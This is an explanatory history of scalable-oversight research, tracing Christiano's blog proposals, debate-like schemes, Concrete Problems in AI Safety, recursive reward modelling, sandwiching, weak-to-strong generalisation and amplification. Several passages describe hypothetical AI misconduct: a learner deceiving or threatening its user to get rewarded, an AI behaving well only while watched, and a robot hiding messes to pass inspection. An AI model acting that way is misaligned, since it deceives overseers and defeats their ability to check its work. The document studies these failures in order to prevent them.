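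The obvious drawback is that an action has to look good to both Arthur and Hugh. If Arthur finds a brilliant chess move that Hugh considers a blunder, Arthur will not play it. Christiano suggested several ways to ease this limit. The imagined Hugh could have hours to think, powerful computers, a staff of assistants or the benefit of hindsight. Hugh could also judge smaller steps, such as which lines of play to explore, rather than the final move. If Arthur makes billions of small decisions each second and the imagined Hugh thinks carefully about every one, the whole system could be much smarter than Hugh. Arthur could also help Hugh oversee a more capable successor. Christiano developed this last idea in a post of 21 December, and it later became amplification.

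Even an overseer who knows the right answer needs to choose ratings carefully. In Christiano's example, Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing. It believes that Hugh, the overseer, knows for certain whether the bridge will hold. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour only 0.01, so Arthur crosses. Hugh can prevent this by rating a detour almost as highly as a safe crossing. If a detour always earns 0.995, a safe crossing 1 and a collapse 0, Arthur takes the detour, because crossing has an expected rating of only 0.99.

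Christiano expected mistakes in such a system to be mild. If Hugh rated actions carelessly, Arthur would do careless work but, unlike an agent with a badly chosen goal, would have no reason to hide the problem. This assumes that developers can build an agent that actually follows predicted approval. Christiano warned that if they searched blindly for programs that scored well, they might get one that maximised approval in tests but did something else later, much as evolution produced people who do not reliably maximise their number of offspring. He later added a note saying that he no longer shared this pessimism and thought such a search could probably produce approval-directed agents.

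Christiano presented the proposal as related to Bostrom's indirect normativity but more realistic. An overseer who judges outcomes may have to evaluate the entire future of the universe, whereas one who judges actions can start with simple agents and grow more capable along with them. Judging actions instead of outcomes made the overseer's limits the central problem. Christiano made the proposal on a blog, in reply to Bostrom and other writers on AI goals, and offered no theorem to support it.

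### What "scalable" meant

Christiano's *Scalable AI control* refers to the steering problem, which came earlier, and appears on the index of February 2016. He called an approach scalable if it would keep working, and preferably work better, as AI systems became more capable. This definition excludes approaches that will eventually fail and those that need a steady supply of new ideas to keep up.

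Capability has no single scale, so he asked that each claim name the kind of progress it covers. His easy examples were faster computers, better optimisation methods and richer models. He would accept a technique that made future systems 1 per cent harder to deploy, but not one that relied on later researchers to discover something unknown. For systems trained on explicit feedback, a simple test is whether the technique would still work if the system were so good at its task that it literally chose whichever output earned the highest reward.

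Two familiar techniques fail the test. In one, the user presses a button to reward a reinforcement learner whenever it does a task well. Christiano thought this would be fine for the systems of the time. But if the learner becomes a world-class party planner, the user can no longer judge its plans, so it is rewarded for plans that look good to the user, whether or not they are. The learner may also find it easier to get the button pressed by deceiving or threatening the user. By contrast, a learner whose income depended on throwing profitable parties would put its full skill into them. As learners improve, the gap between what they can do for the user and what they can do for other ends widens.

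The other technique is imitation. Engineers record an expert driver's actions and the car's sensor readings, then train a model to predict what the expert would do. The car does whatever the model predicts. A person takes hundreds of milliseconds to react to brake lights, so the model learns that delay too. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car travels more than eight metres in 300 milliseconds. A better learner would only reproduce the delay more accurately, while a system trained to avoid crashes could brake at once. As AI improves, the reward button becomes dangerous and imitation only falls behind, but Christiano counted both as failures because neither keeps pace with progress in AI.

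He credited the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky had founded, with the habit of imagining a perfect optimiser. He called this view of scalability "distinctive to MIRI" and "a great aspect of their methodology". His own version was narrower because he considered only objectives defined by feedback, while MIRI would consider a system that optimised any precisely defined objective.

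This credit is the most direct textual evidence in the early posts for the account in which EA-adjacent writers supplied the ideas. It is specific, and it comes from Christiano, who knew the matter best. Still, the habit was not unique to MIRI. The 1989 definition of an interactive proof already required the verifier to reject false claims no matter what a prover with unlimited computing power did, and Christiano had the training to know that. He credited MIRI with applying this standard to AI systems and their objectives.

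He disagreed with MIRI about what to work on. Its agenda depended on a long-term vision of how to align advanced AI, and most of the critics he knew rejected that vision, so progress on the agenda would not persuade them. In *Unsupervised learning and AI control* he recommended working on existing kinds of reinforcement learning. He wrote that few people thought this work was possible and also thought it might be necessary. AI researchers had told him that future systems would pick up human concepts without explicit feedback, which would remove much of the difficulty. His impression was that most MIRI researchers thought humanity was probably doomed if it had only today's reinforcement learning.

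He guessed that doing nothing would be enough. His method assumed that reward design would stop improving, though he thought this implausible. He compared himself to an engineer who imagines unsafe cars to invent safety features. He also considered building a small-scale model of the future, in which a reinforcement learner stands in for the human and gets help from an assistant with far more computing power. The experimenters would design the assistant so that the learner achieved its aims nearly as well as if it had the assistant's resources. This might have allowed researchers to study oversight before superhuman systems existed, but he saw a good chance that solutions would work in the model and fail with people, or the reverse.

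### Two teams and an employer

Christiano's *Adversarial collaboration* is the early post that most resembles the later debate game. Its exact date is unknown, but it probably dates from 2014 or earlier, because his round-up *Recent AI safety work* marks it as "older" than the posts listed near it. He cannot have posted the round-up before 21 December 2014, because it links to a post from that day. The place of *Adversarial collaboration* on the Arbital index shows that it came at least two years before *AI safety via debate*.

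Christiano describes an employer whose staff are much cleverer than the employer is. If their job is to arrange components on a chip, the employer can test each layout and pay for the best. But if their job is to design an AI that is smarter than everyone involved and will act on its own, testing cannot reveal whether the AI shares the employer's values. An AI that secretly served the staff would behave well while the employer was watching. The employer could accept only proposals that are understandable and clearly good, but the staff would then put their ingenuity into being convincing, and guarding against this might be harder than inventing the design oneself.

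Christiano's remedy is to hire two teams. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Team A proposes an idea and earns a reward if the employer judges it good.
2. Team B tries to convince the employer that the idea is bad.
3. Team A answers the criticism or changes the idea, possibly over several rounds.
4. The employer accepts the idea, rejects it and rewards team B, or declares a tie, in which case the employer does not use the idea and team B gets nothing.

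The tie protects the employer against a critic who tries to win without finding flaws. Team B might say that a problem is serious but too subtle to explain, or try to frighten the employer. By declaring a tie, the employer can play safe without rewarding such tactics. Christiano also wanted team B to find significant flaws, because a cleverer team will always find some way to improve a plan.

Ideally team B would be smarter than team A, have longer to think, and be able to listen in on team A's reasoning. If the teams were machines, he suggested, they might share the same mental state, so that team A could hide nothing. Human employers have never had this option, and it is one of the few places where he sets the metaphor aside and addresses the AI problem directly.

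The rewards could still fail if team B went easy on an idea that it wanted the employer to adopt, so both teams must care far more about winning than about what the employer does afterwards. If the employer rejects a plan and asks for another, a new team should write it so that team A cannot profit from its own failure. Christiano was also unsure what to reward team A for. If a plan only has to sound good, team A will keep sending flawed ones, but if it has to survive team B's attack, team A may design it so that team B cannot explain what is wrong. He considered adding a team C, better equipped than the others, to look for flaws in the plans that survived.

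Christiano credited parts of the proposal to discussion with Katja Grace, a researcher known for her surveys of AI experts, and told readers that the whole proposal was a metaphor for the AI control problem. The post contains no complexity theory. It has no provers or verifiers, no complexity class and no limit on the length of an argument, and it does not mention the competing provers that theorists had studied since 1988. Christiano also did not try to prove that honest teams would win. He came up with the idea of two capable opponents before a weaker judge by thinking about employees and talking to a friend who shared his concerns. This is evidence that the idea had an informal origin, although a theorist might have known the older games without thinking they were relevant.

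### Wagers over an argument

The same round-up groups *Adversarial collaboration* with *Of arguments and wagers*, which has much more of the structure found in complexity theory. Alice and Bob disagree about something, and both want to convince Judy, who has little time and knows little about the subject. Christiano lets them bet on what Judy would conclude if she heard them out.

Suppose Alice and Bob are each confident enough to risk $200 to win $100. Judy can accept both bets. She then collects $200 from the loser and pays the winner $100, so she makes $100 whichever side she picks. This pays for her time without giving her a reason to favour either side. If Alice and Bob will only accept nearly matching odds, she can take those odds as her answer and skip the argument.

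Repeating this for every claim within the argument saves more. If Alice summarises a study and Bob objects, they can bet on whose summary Judy would prefer. If they disagree about the number of trees in North America, for example, they can split the total among Canada, the United States and Mexico, then keep dividing the area in dispute until they disagree only about the trees on one hill. Judy can settle that without knowing about the rest of the continent.

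This is close to the halving game from *Alternation*, in which an opponent follows a false claim down to a single false step. Like that game, it works only if somebody knows which part of the total is false. Christiano called the case where both sides know all the facts the easiest, and relied on probabilities and bets for other cases.

Christiano also estimated how much of Judy's attention this could save. Alice and Bob could stake points that represent minutes of her attention instead of dollars. He advised that if they make N similar claims, they should stake at most 1/√N of the total supply on each, so that luck does not decide the outcome. With 60 minutes of attention and 100 claims, each stake can be six minutes, so the stakes total 600 minutes, ten times the attention Judy has available. He noted that the gap "can grow exponentially" if each claim rests on its own argument.

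The post names no complexity class, but its mathematics suggests that Christiano was thinking about recursion and the resources it requires. One example also hints at complexity theory, as Bob says that an algorithm is efficient and then tries to win on the technicality that "efficient" means "polynomial time". Christiano said he had devised the scheme as a way to delegate decisions to very intelligent machines. In the round-up he wrote that he was keen to test unusual forms of debate, though he called their connection to AI safety "more impressionistic". His motive was AI safety, but much of his method resembled complexity theory. The post cites neither a theorem nor a blogger as its source.

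### Unreliable agents and unreliable users

In *Delegating to a mixed crowd*, probably from late 2014, Christiano imagined ten programs with human-level abilities. One or two are helpful and the others may be malicious, but the overseer does not know which are which. Each program starts with a budget of points, which it can spend on computing time. Any program may propose an action and claim that the overseer would approve of it, and any other may challenge that claim. The two then argue, and the overseer decides. If the challenge succeeds, the challenger takes points from the proposer. If the truthful side usually wins these arguments, malicious programs that interfere will lose their points to helpful ones.

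The scheme depends entirely on the arguments, which may be frequent, complicated and conducted by very clever parties, while the overseer has almost no time to spare. Christiano hoped that wagers would direct attention to the claims in real dispute. He said he did not know whether the whole scheme would work, but suggested that repeating it might "amplify" slightly helpful agents into very helpful ones. He later used the word "amplify" again.

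Christiano's doctoral research at Berkeley also concerned a learner that receives input from honest and dishonest parties and cannot tell them apart. *Manipulation-resistant online learning* (Christiano, 2017) gives the example of an online marketplace that recommends merchants based on reviews. A dishonest merchant can learn to manipulate this reward signal by paying for good reviews, and a system that successfully recommends well-reviewed merchants will then harm its honest users.

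The dissertation builds on online learning, a standard model in which a learner makes a series of decisions and suffers a loss after each one. The learner's regret is the difference between its total loss and the loss it would have had from following the best single strategy from the start. Christiano added users, each of whom reports the loss from decisions made on their behalf. An unknown set of them is honest, and the rest may coordinate and lie as they please. He proved limits on the regret of the honest users alone.

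In the simplest case, the extra regret per user is roughly √(kα), where k is the number of decisions per user and α is the fraction of manipulative users. If 4 per cent of users are manipulative and each user makes 100 decisions, the extra regret is about 2, or 0.02 per decision, ignoring constant factors. After 10,000 decisions it is about 20, or 0.002 per decision. The guarantee is weak at first, but knowledge of a social network can strengthen it. If only one in 2,500 of the honest users' connections leads to a manipulator, the extra regret on a user's first decision falls from 0.2 to 0.02.

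The ten programs resemble the mixed crowd, but a marketplace customer finds out whether a purchase went well, so an honest report is informative. The overseer of the ten programs may never learn whether an action was good, and has to rely on arguments instead of reports. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that the blog proposal works.

The dates do not show that either the post or the academic work came from the other. The post probably preceded Christiano's two 2016 papers on manipulation, *Collaborative Prediction with Expert Advice* and *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems*. But he had already published, at STOC in 2014, the learning method that the dissertation relies on. He was evidently thinking about untrusted advice in both settings at the same time, which fits the account that blogging and academic research were not separate sources.

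### Guarantees, and rewards on a few episodes

In *Online guarantees and AI control*, posted in April 2015, Christiano argued more openly in an academic style, by reduction from one capability to another. He asked whether researchers could use a system that does one thing well to build a system that does something else. An online guarantee is a natural starting point because it holds for any sequence of events. An ordinary statistical guarantee requires new cases to resemble the training data, and an AI that changes the world around it may violate that condition.

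A textbook result shows how strong such guarantees can be. Suppose a learner has 16 advisers, each decision leads to a loss between 0 and 1, and the learner sees afterwards what loss each adviser's choice would have led to. Over 10,000 decisions, the learner can keep its expected total loss no more than about 118 above the best adviser's, even if an opponent fixed the losses in advance to mislead it. That averages little more than 1 per cent of the maximum loss per decision. The guarantee limits the total loss but does not rule out one disastrous mistake.

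Feedback can also be impractical to give after every decision. Christiano's essay on semi-supervised reinforcement learning, written before June 2016, turned this into a technical problem. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the system sees its reward after every episode, or attempt at a task. In the semi-supervised version, it sees the reward on only a few episodes but still aims to do well on all of them. The overseer may pick those episodes at random, or the system may request a rating and incur a penalty for it.

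Suppose an AI writes 10,000 summaries and an editor can check 100 of them thoroughly against the originals. If the AI learned only from those 100, it would waste the other 9,900. It could instead use the checked summaries to learn which visible features, such as unsupported names and figures, tend to go with a low score, and then look for those features in the rest. With a good method, the AI would learn almost as quickly as if the editor had checked everything.

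The name and the basic idea have a precedent in semi-supervised learning, where a program learns from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Christiano applied the idea to rewards and treated the scarcity of an overseer's time as a problem in AI control. Unlike the two teams or the mixed crowd, this setup was one researchers could test on existing systems, by hiding most of the rewards in a video game. But it assumes that the editor gives the right score whenever the editor checks. It therefore deals with the quantity of an AI's work but not with flaws that even a thorough check would not reveal. Amodei and colleagues adopted the essay's formulation in June 2016.

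## The 2016 paper that named the problem

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published in June 2016, gave scalable oversight its name. Three of its six authors, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané, worked at Google Brain, Google's deep-learning research group. The others were Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford, Paul Christiano of Berkeley and John Schulman of OpenAI. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, the post announcing the paper on Google's research blog, Olah (2016) called most earlier discussion of AI risk "very hypothetical and speculative" and wanted to ground it in real machine-learning research.

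The paper deals with accidents, meaning unintended harm that results from poor design. Amodei and colleagues classify accidents by where the design went wrong. A designer may give a system the wrong objective, or may choose the right one but build a system that still does harm while it is learning or when conditions change. Scalable oversight covers a further case, in which the designer can evaluate the right objective but doing so often is impractical.

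*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* uses an office-cleaning robot as its running example. The robot should throw away a stray candy wrapper but put aside a stray phone, which probably belongs to someone. Amodei discussed the example in an August 2016 podcast interview, which Conn (2016) published as *Transcript*. He said the robot could always get the right answer by asking everyone who might own each object, but no one could sell a robot that did so. The people in the office know whose phone it is, and the only obstacle is the time it takes to ask them.

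The true objective for the whole job might be how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. Nobody can carry out that inspection for every training example, so the robot has to learn from signals that are easier to check, such as whether the user seems happy or whether any dirt is visible. A robot that learns only from these signals may do damage that people don't notice at a quick look.

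"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" calls the problem "scalable supervision" in its abstract and "Scalable Oversight" in the section heading, and uses both terms in its overview. It does not define "scalable". In Christiano's earlier post, an approach was scalable if it would keep working as AI became more capable. In the 2016 paper, the word fits a more ordinary meaning, that a small amount of human judgement has to cover a large amount of work. The word may have come from Christiano, but engineers use it for anything that copes with growth.

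### Making a few evaluations go further

The paper's main proposal is semi-supervised reinforcement learning, the setup from Christiano's essay in which only a few episodes are rated. Amodei and colleagues were most interested in the version where the agent chooses which episodes are rated, and they listed several ways to learn from the unrated ones.

One way to use the unrated episodes is to train a reward model on the rated ones and use its estimates for the rest, giving less weight to uncertain estimates. Another is to learn from the unrated episodes how the environment works, which requires no rewards. For example, a robot might learn from a rated episode that reaching a charging station earns ten points. If an unrated episode shows that a corridor leads to the station, the robot can infer that entering the corridor is worthwhile.

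The agent can also look for easily obtained signals that predict the one that is hard to obtain. The cleaning robot might learn that the answer to "is the room clean?" predicts the result of a detailed inspection well, and later that visible dirt predicts the answer well. It also has to learn when each signal stops being reliable.

Amodei and colleagues suggested that this would encourage honesty. If the robot hides a mess under the rug, the user's reaction no longer predicts the true reward, and the robot loses a useful source of information. But this works only if the thorough inspection includes looking under the rug. If the inspector never finds the mess, the inspection agrees with the user's reaction, and the robot is rewarded for hiding messes. Amodei and colleagues did specify that the thorough evaluation must be reliable.

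"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggested a first experiment using simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart, with the reward shown on a random 10 per cent of episodes. In 1,000 episodes the learner would see about 100 rewards. If it learned only from the episodes with visible rewards, it would need about 10,000 episodes to see as many rewards as an ordinary learner sees in 1,000. The experiment would measure how much of this tenfold disadvantage the learner can overcome by also using the episodes with hidden rewards. The paper described success as quite likely because the rewards in these tasks are so simple.

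"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" next proposed experiments with Atari video games. An agent might ask for the true reward a few times, notice that it matches the score on the screen, and then learn almost entirely from the display. Researchers could make this harder by letting the agent change the displayed score without changing the true reward. In the last step, a person would provide the rewards for a task where the reward is much more complex, such as robot locomotion.

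The paper also describes two approaches that do not require ratings of individual decisions:

- **Distant supervision:** the user gives the system general facts or unreliable hints. For example, a user can tell a language system that sentences contain at least one noun on average, or write rules that each generate many rough labels. Similarly, an office manager might tell the robot that about 2 per cent of the objects on the floor belong to someone. If the robot has put aside 400 objects out of 1,000, it is being far too cautious, and nobody had to check a single object to show this. Extending such methods to agents is difficult because many of them assume independent examples, whereas an agent's actions affect what it encounters next.
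- **Hierarchical reinforcement learning:** a top-level agent makes a few broad decisions over long periods and delegates the work to sub-agents, which may delegate it further. Each agent rewards those below it for completing their parts. A person then needs to reward only the top-level agent, and only occasionally, while the sub-agents get frequent rewards from above. The authors called this approach particularly promising. They also noted that a sub-agent may work against the top-level agent's goals, just as the top-level agent may work against the person's.

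Delegation down a hierarchy is meant here to give the agents more feedback. It looks a little like amplification, since both divide up work, but it doesn't make the person at the top a better judge.

### What the authors borrowed

By their own account, Amodei and colleagues took the paper's main proposal for scalable oversight, semi-supervised reinforcement learning, from a blog post. They say in a footnote that their discussion of it "draws heavily on an informal essay" by one of them, and link to Christiano's blog. They also say, without specifying which, that parts of the paper were inspired by informal writing by two of them, and cite Christiano's blog and a June 2015 post by Steinhardt on long-term and short-term challenges in AI safety.

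"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" distinguishes its approach from that of the "Futurist Community", a heading under which it discusses Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and MIRI. It describes their work as more philosophical, and its own focus as "the empirical study of practical safety problems in modern machine learning systems". It mentions the posts by Christiano and Steinhardt under a different heading, among other calls for work on safety. The separation was less clear in practice, since Christiano had co-written a 2014 paper with Yudkowsky.

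Amodei described both influences in the interview that Conn published. He had found a fair amount of research on unsafe machine-learning systems, but it was scattered among groups that paid little attention to one another. He had also read Bostrom and Yudkowsky and found them thought-provoking, though he wanted to stick to systems that people were building or would soon build. He saw the paper as filling the gap between these two bodies of work.

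The oversight section of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" takes its main formulation from the blog and its techniques from mainstream machine learning. It cites 2014 research on active reward learning, research on distant supervision in language processing, and Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton's 1993 work on "feudal" reinforcement learning. The section contains no amplification, debate or complexity theory, and none of the paper's 170 references is on interactive proofs.

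*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* comes closest to describing AI systems that check each other in its section on reward hacking, where a system earns a high reward in a way the designer did not intend. The paper imagines a reward function that is itself an agent and looks for situations that the main system rates highly but a person would rate poorly. It compares this to generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces fakes and another learns to detect them. The checking agent would have to be more powerful than the system it checks, "in a somewhat subtle sense". Christiano had also wanted the critics in *Adversarial collaboration* to be smarter than the team they criticised, but the paper cites work on generative adversarial networks and not his post.

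Christiano had already asked in his posts how to supervise an agent whose work the overseer cannot judge, using the examples of the party planner and the employer with two clever teams. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) drew on his essay about scarce rewards, but its definition of scalable oversight did not include this harder question.

### Another name for the harder question

On 27 July 2016 MIRI announced *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a research agenda by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016). One of its eight topics covered the harder question under the name "informed oversight", the problem of how to train a system to act in ways that help an intelligent overseer assess its performance accurately. In this problem the overseer has time to look but may not understand what the system has done.

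MIRI announced the agenda in *New paper* (2016), which includes a chart comparing it with *Concrete Problems*. The chart links informed oversight and scalable oversight with a tilde, which marks similarities that are sometimes very rough, rather than an equals sign, which marks different names for the same concept. Taylor and colleagues placed the problem of having too little data to determine the right reward under another topic, on recognising ambiguous cases. They also wrote that conversations with Christiano had inspired some of their topics, so he influenced both agendas.

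Researchers were still using the narrow meaning two years later. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) described scalable oversight as the problem of training an agent "with sparse human feedback" and called it a narrower version of their own problem. They listed informed oversight among the MIRI topics closest to their approach. But they used the word "scalable" in Christiano's broader sense, for techniques that would continue to work on agents with superhuman abilities. "Scalable oversight" later took on this broader meaning.

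### Recursive reward modelling

Leike and colleagues, who did this work at DeepMind, wanted to train agents on tasks whose results people cannot evaluate directly. The results may be too technical, like machine code, or too slow to appear, like the effects of a new gene on an ecosystem. Their solution, recursive reward modelling, uses agents trained on easier tasks to help the user evaluate the next agent:

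1. The user trains a first agent through a reward model, on a task that the user can judge.
2. That agent helps the user judge the work of a second agent on a harder task.
3. The second agent helps with a third, and so on.

Suppose the final task is to write a fantasy novel. Reading and judging every draft would take far too long, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. Most educated people could do this work, so the user can train the assistants by ordinary reward modelling.

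The approach assumes that evaluating a result is usually easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that this can fail for yes-or-no questions, because checking a bare "yes" may be as hard as answering the question. They think the assumption holds again if the user also asks for an explanation, since checking an explanation is typically easier than finding one. But explanations can be very long or misleading, so this does not always work.

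The evaluation may also be incomplete. If no assistant checks whether the novel plagiarises another book, the agent writing it could copy one. The user can train one agent to propose a list of things to check and another to look for omissions. Errors may also build up from one agent to the next. If each of ten stages made 2 per cent of the remaining correct judgments wrong, and nothing corrected them, about 18 per cent would be wrong by the end. Leike and colleagues left open whether training could reduce such errors.

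They supported the plan with an analogy from complexity theory, which they credited to *AI safety via debate*, published earlier that year. When a user judges an agent's proposal without help, the situation resembles NP. With an assistant, the agent proposes a plan x, the assistant responds with y, perhaps an objection, and the user judges x in light of y. The question is then whether some x withstands every y. Each further assistant adds another alternation, as in the game between the organiser and the saboteur.

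Leike and colleagues cite the common belief that P and NP differ to support their assumption that evaluating an outcome is often easier than producing it. This support is modest because the complexity classes concern the hardest cases. The analogy also holds only if the assistant finds the most damaging y and the user judges the final exchange correctly, and training guarantees neither. Still, the paper shows that by 2018 industrial researchers were combining complexity theory with a concern about superhuman agents that Christiano had written about on his blog.

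### Sandwiching, and a new definition

Such a method is hard to test on a system that nobody can evaluate, because nobody can tell whether the method worked. Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy, proposed practising on cases where somebody can tell. Cotra presented the idea as a personal view in a 2021 post, *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*.

The post starts with GPT-3, a 2020 language model from OpenAI. It had learned from enough medical text that it could perhaps give better health advice than strangers on Reddit. But it was trained to continue a text as some random internet user might, so its answers did not reliably use that medical information. Cotra wanted to find out how people with less medical knowledge than the model could get and recognise its best advice.

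The proposed method, "sandwiching", places a model between two groups of people, one less capable than the model at some task and one more capable. The less capable group has to get the model to perform as well as the experts could make it perform. For instance, people who cannot program might train a model to write code, with professional programmers as the standard. Cotra expected the less capable group to need some combination of AI assistants, simpler explanations, better training, and ways to split the problem among many people. The post cites HCH, Christiano's imagined tree of people who consult one another, for splitting the problem.

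In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) turned the post into an experimental programme at the AI company Anthropic. They stressed that the non-experts must not use any help from the experts, including their existing writing. The experts grade the result only after the non-experts are satisfied with it. Researchers can then revise the method and try again. The eventual aim is a method that works on the first attempt, because nobody will be able to grade the results from a system that surpasses every expert.

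Their own experiment was simpler. Participants could talk to a chatbot but not retrain it, and an answer key replaced the experts. Two groups of five people each answered 100 multiple-choice questions. One group answered specialised exam questions from the MMLU benchmark. The other answered questions about stories of around 5,000 words, which normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read, with only five minutes per question. On both tasks, people with the chatbot scored about 10 percentage points higher than the chatbot alone, and up to 36 points higher than people without it.

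These results cover only four of the five people in each group. The researchers left out one person per task who had done far better than the rest unaided, scoring 84 per cent against 57 on the exam questions and 89 against 49 on the stories. These two had also beaten the model, so they did not belong in the less capable group. The exclusion fits the design, but it leaves only eight people. The chatbot was also unreliable rather than deliberately deceptive, so the experiment shows that people can get useful help from an imperfect model but gives little evidence about a deceptive one.

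The two tasks also limit the overseer in different ways. The exam questions require knowledge that most people lack, whereas anyone fluent in English could answer the story questions given enough time. The story task is therefore closer to the problem in the 2016 paper, where the user could judge the office but did not have hours to spare.

Bowman and colleagues defined scalable oversight by ability, as supervision that stays effective after models reach broadly human-level performance. They cited *Concrete Problems* for this definition, although the 2016 paper defines the problem by the cost of supervision. Amodei and Olah co-wrote both papers, so the change was not a misreading by outsiders. By 2022 both worked at Anthropic.

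### Weak-to-strong generalisation and usage since 2023

Once the problem was defined by ability, researchers could try to solve it without improving the overseer. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues trained a strong model on labels from a weaker one to see whether the strong model could outperform its supervisor. Suppose a model that already knows arithmetic trains on 1,000 sums, 200 of which contain random mistakes. Addition is the simplest rule that fits most of the answers, so the model may learn to add correctly despite the mistakes. But if the supervisor always forgets to carry, the mistakes also follow a rule, which the model may learn instead.

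*AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, adds that people will struggle to confirm that the strong model has gone beyond its supervisor if they do not know the right answers. The survey also reports proposals by Jan Leike, lead author on the 2018 DeepMind paper, to combine the approaches. People would split a task into small pieces and supervise each piece with reward models trained by weak-to-strong generalisation.

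Burns and colleagues used "scalable oversight" for techniques that improve people's ability to supervise, such as critiques by other models and splitting problems into parts. They contrasted these with their own approach, which accepts weak supervision and relies on the model to generalise beyond it. By this distinction, much of the 2016 section on scalable oversight would no longer count as scalable oversight. Semi-supervised reinforcement learning doesn't improve the user's judgement and relies on the agent to generalise from a few ratings. Distant supervision is even closer to *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, because it trains a system on labels that may be wrong.

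The definition by ability has since become common. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) repeats the 2022 definition almost word for word and cites Bowman and colleagues for it. It also points out that when a system trained with scalable oversight appears to misbehave, the overseer may not know whether the system made a mistake or a good decision that they don't understand. This problem doesn't arise in the cleaning robot example, because an office worker who sees the robot throw away a phone knows it is a mistake.

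Researchers still disagree about which methods the term includes. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) keeps the 2023 contrast between improving human supervision and using unreliable supervision. In September 2026 Zhang and colleagues listed weak-to-strong training under scalable oversight, which they defined as the question of how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger system. They cited the 2022 paper for that definition, which fits their starting point in interactive proofs. The 2016 definition would have led them to semi-supervised learning instead, because the cleaning robot's owner knows the right answer but is too busy to keep giving it.

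## Amplification, from blog posts to the 2018 OpenAI experiments

Amplification is Christiano's proposal for overseers who could not judge the work even with plenty of time, whereas *Concrete Problems* assumed an overseer who lacked only the time. Christiano developed amplification on his blog between 2014 and 2017, and OpenAI published the first experiments in October 2018.

### From bootstrapping to HCH and ALBA

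On 21 December 2014, three weeks after he proposed agents that act on predicted approval, Christiano asked where to find an overseer smart enough for them. He suggested that Hugh, the overseer, could consult Arthur, the agent, while rating Arthur's proposed actions. Hugh would also oversee the Arthur he consulted, with help from another Arthur, and so on without end. Nobody has to build this chain, because a model can learn to predict Hugh's ratings from a sample. In what Christiano called bootstrapping, Arthur gives Hugh better help as it improves, and Hugh's ratings improve too.

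Christiano described the endless version more precisely on 29 January 2016. In his example, Hugh has a machine that answers every question just as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh is consulting a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano called this HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH", and credited Yudkowsky with suggesting a recursive acronym. HCH relies on an unlimited number of people, each of whom may think only briefly, instead of the one imagined person with practically unlimited time in his 2012 proposal.

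Nobody can build HCH, but a learned predictor of Hugh could replace the perfect copies. Christiano noted that such a system could not be more capable than its predictor, and he did not know whether it would be as capable. He also saw a conflict between capability and safety, because if Hugh is wary of the answers he receives, he is less likely to be misled but will also get less done.

ALBA, which Christiano proposed in early 2016, turned bootstrapping into an explicit training procedure. A person trains a weak agent, uses many copies of it to train a stronger one, then repeats the process with the stronger one. Ought, a research organisation that worked on Christiano's schemes, reviewed them in *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*. According to that review, the code Christiano wrote for ALBA gave each question a budget of calls. Whoever handled the question divided its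 budget among the subquestions, which kept the tree of questions finite.

### Capability amplification

In October 2016 Christiano separated the part of the procedure that makes an agent smarter and called it capability amplification. He thought it might be easier to define a process that improves any way of behaving than to write down what makes an AI's behaviour good, which he considered hopeless.

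His example was a system that cannot determine whether salt or sugar dissolves better in water. A person with 20 seconds asks it how to measure solubility, then how much of each substance dissolves in a litre. The system's answers are 360 grams of salt and 2 kilograms of sugar, so the person concludes that sugar is nearly six times as soluble, which the system could not have worked out alone.

Christiano also asked how far repeated amplification could go. He called a level of ability reachable if a chain of agents can start with one that does nothing and end at that level, with each agent no better than the amplified version of the one before. An obstruction is a threshold of ability that no agent below it can cross, even when amplified.

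Christiano gave an artificial example of an obstruction, in which a person's brain stores a random yes or no for every string of bits, and the only way to learn an answer is to read the string to that person at one bit per second. An amplification procedure that lasts an hour cannot find the answer for a string of 3,601 bits, however many copies of the agent take part. He hoped that researchers would search for obstructions and for procedures that overcome them at the same time, until the two searches met.

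### The training loop

The loop works as follows:

1. Start with a model, A(0), that answers at random.
2. Give a person, H, a hard question. H writes subquestions, sends each one to a copy of the current model, A(n), and uses the replies to answer the original question.
3. Do this for many questions, and record each question with H's final answer.
4. Train a new model, A(n+1), to give those answers directly, without subquestions.
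5. Go back to step 2 with A(n+1) in place of A(n).

Step 2 is amplification and step 4 is distillation. Alignment researcher Evan Hubinger writes the amplified system as Amp(M), a person answering a question with access to a model M. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), he defines imitative amplification as repeatedly training M to imitate Amp(M). When M has nothing left to learn from this training, it answers every question as Amp(M) does, which is the definition of HCH.

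*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) uses the example of deciding which of two public transit designs is better. An AI could imitate human judgements, but these may be poor. It could learn from the results of past designs, but those take about ten years to appear. The human expert, H, therefore splits the question into three: which design is more useful, which costs less, and what could go wrong with each. H then splits the cost question into construction costs, maintenance costs, and how to weigh present costs against future ones.

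Suppose the replies are that a tram would cost $900 million to build and $20 million a year to run, and a bus network $300 million to build and $50 million a year to run. Over 30 years the tram costs $1.5 billion and the buses $1.8 billion, so the tram is cheaper. But if the city discounts future costs by 5 per cent a year, the tram costs about $1.21 billion and the buses about $1.07 billion. The result therefore depends on the reply about how to weigh present against future costs, and that reply depends partly on how patient the city's residents are. Christiano and his co-authors hoped that the model would learn such value judgements from H along with the facts.

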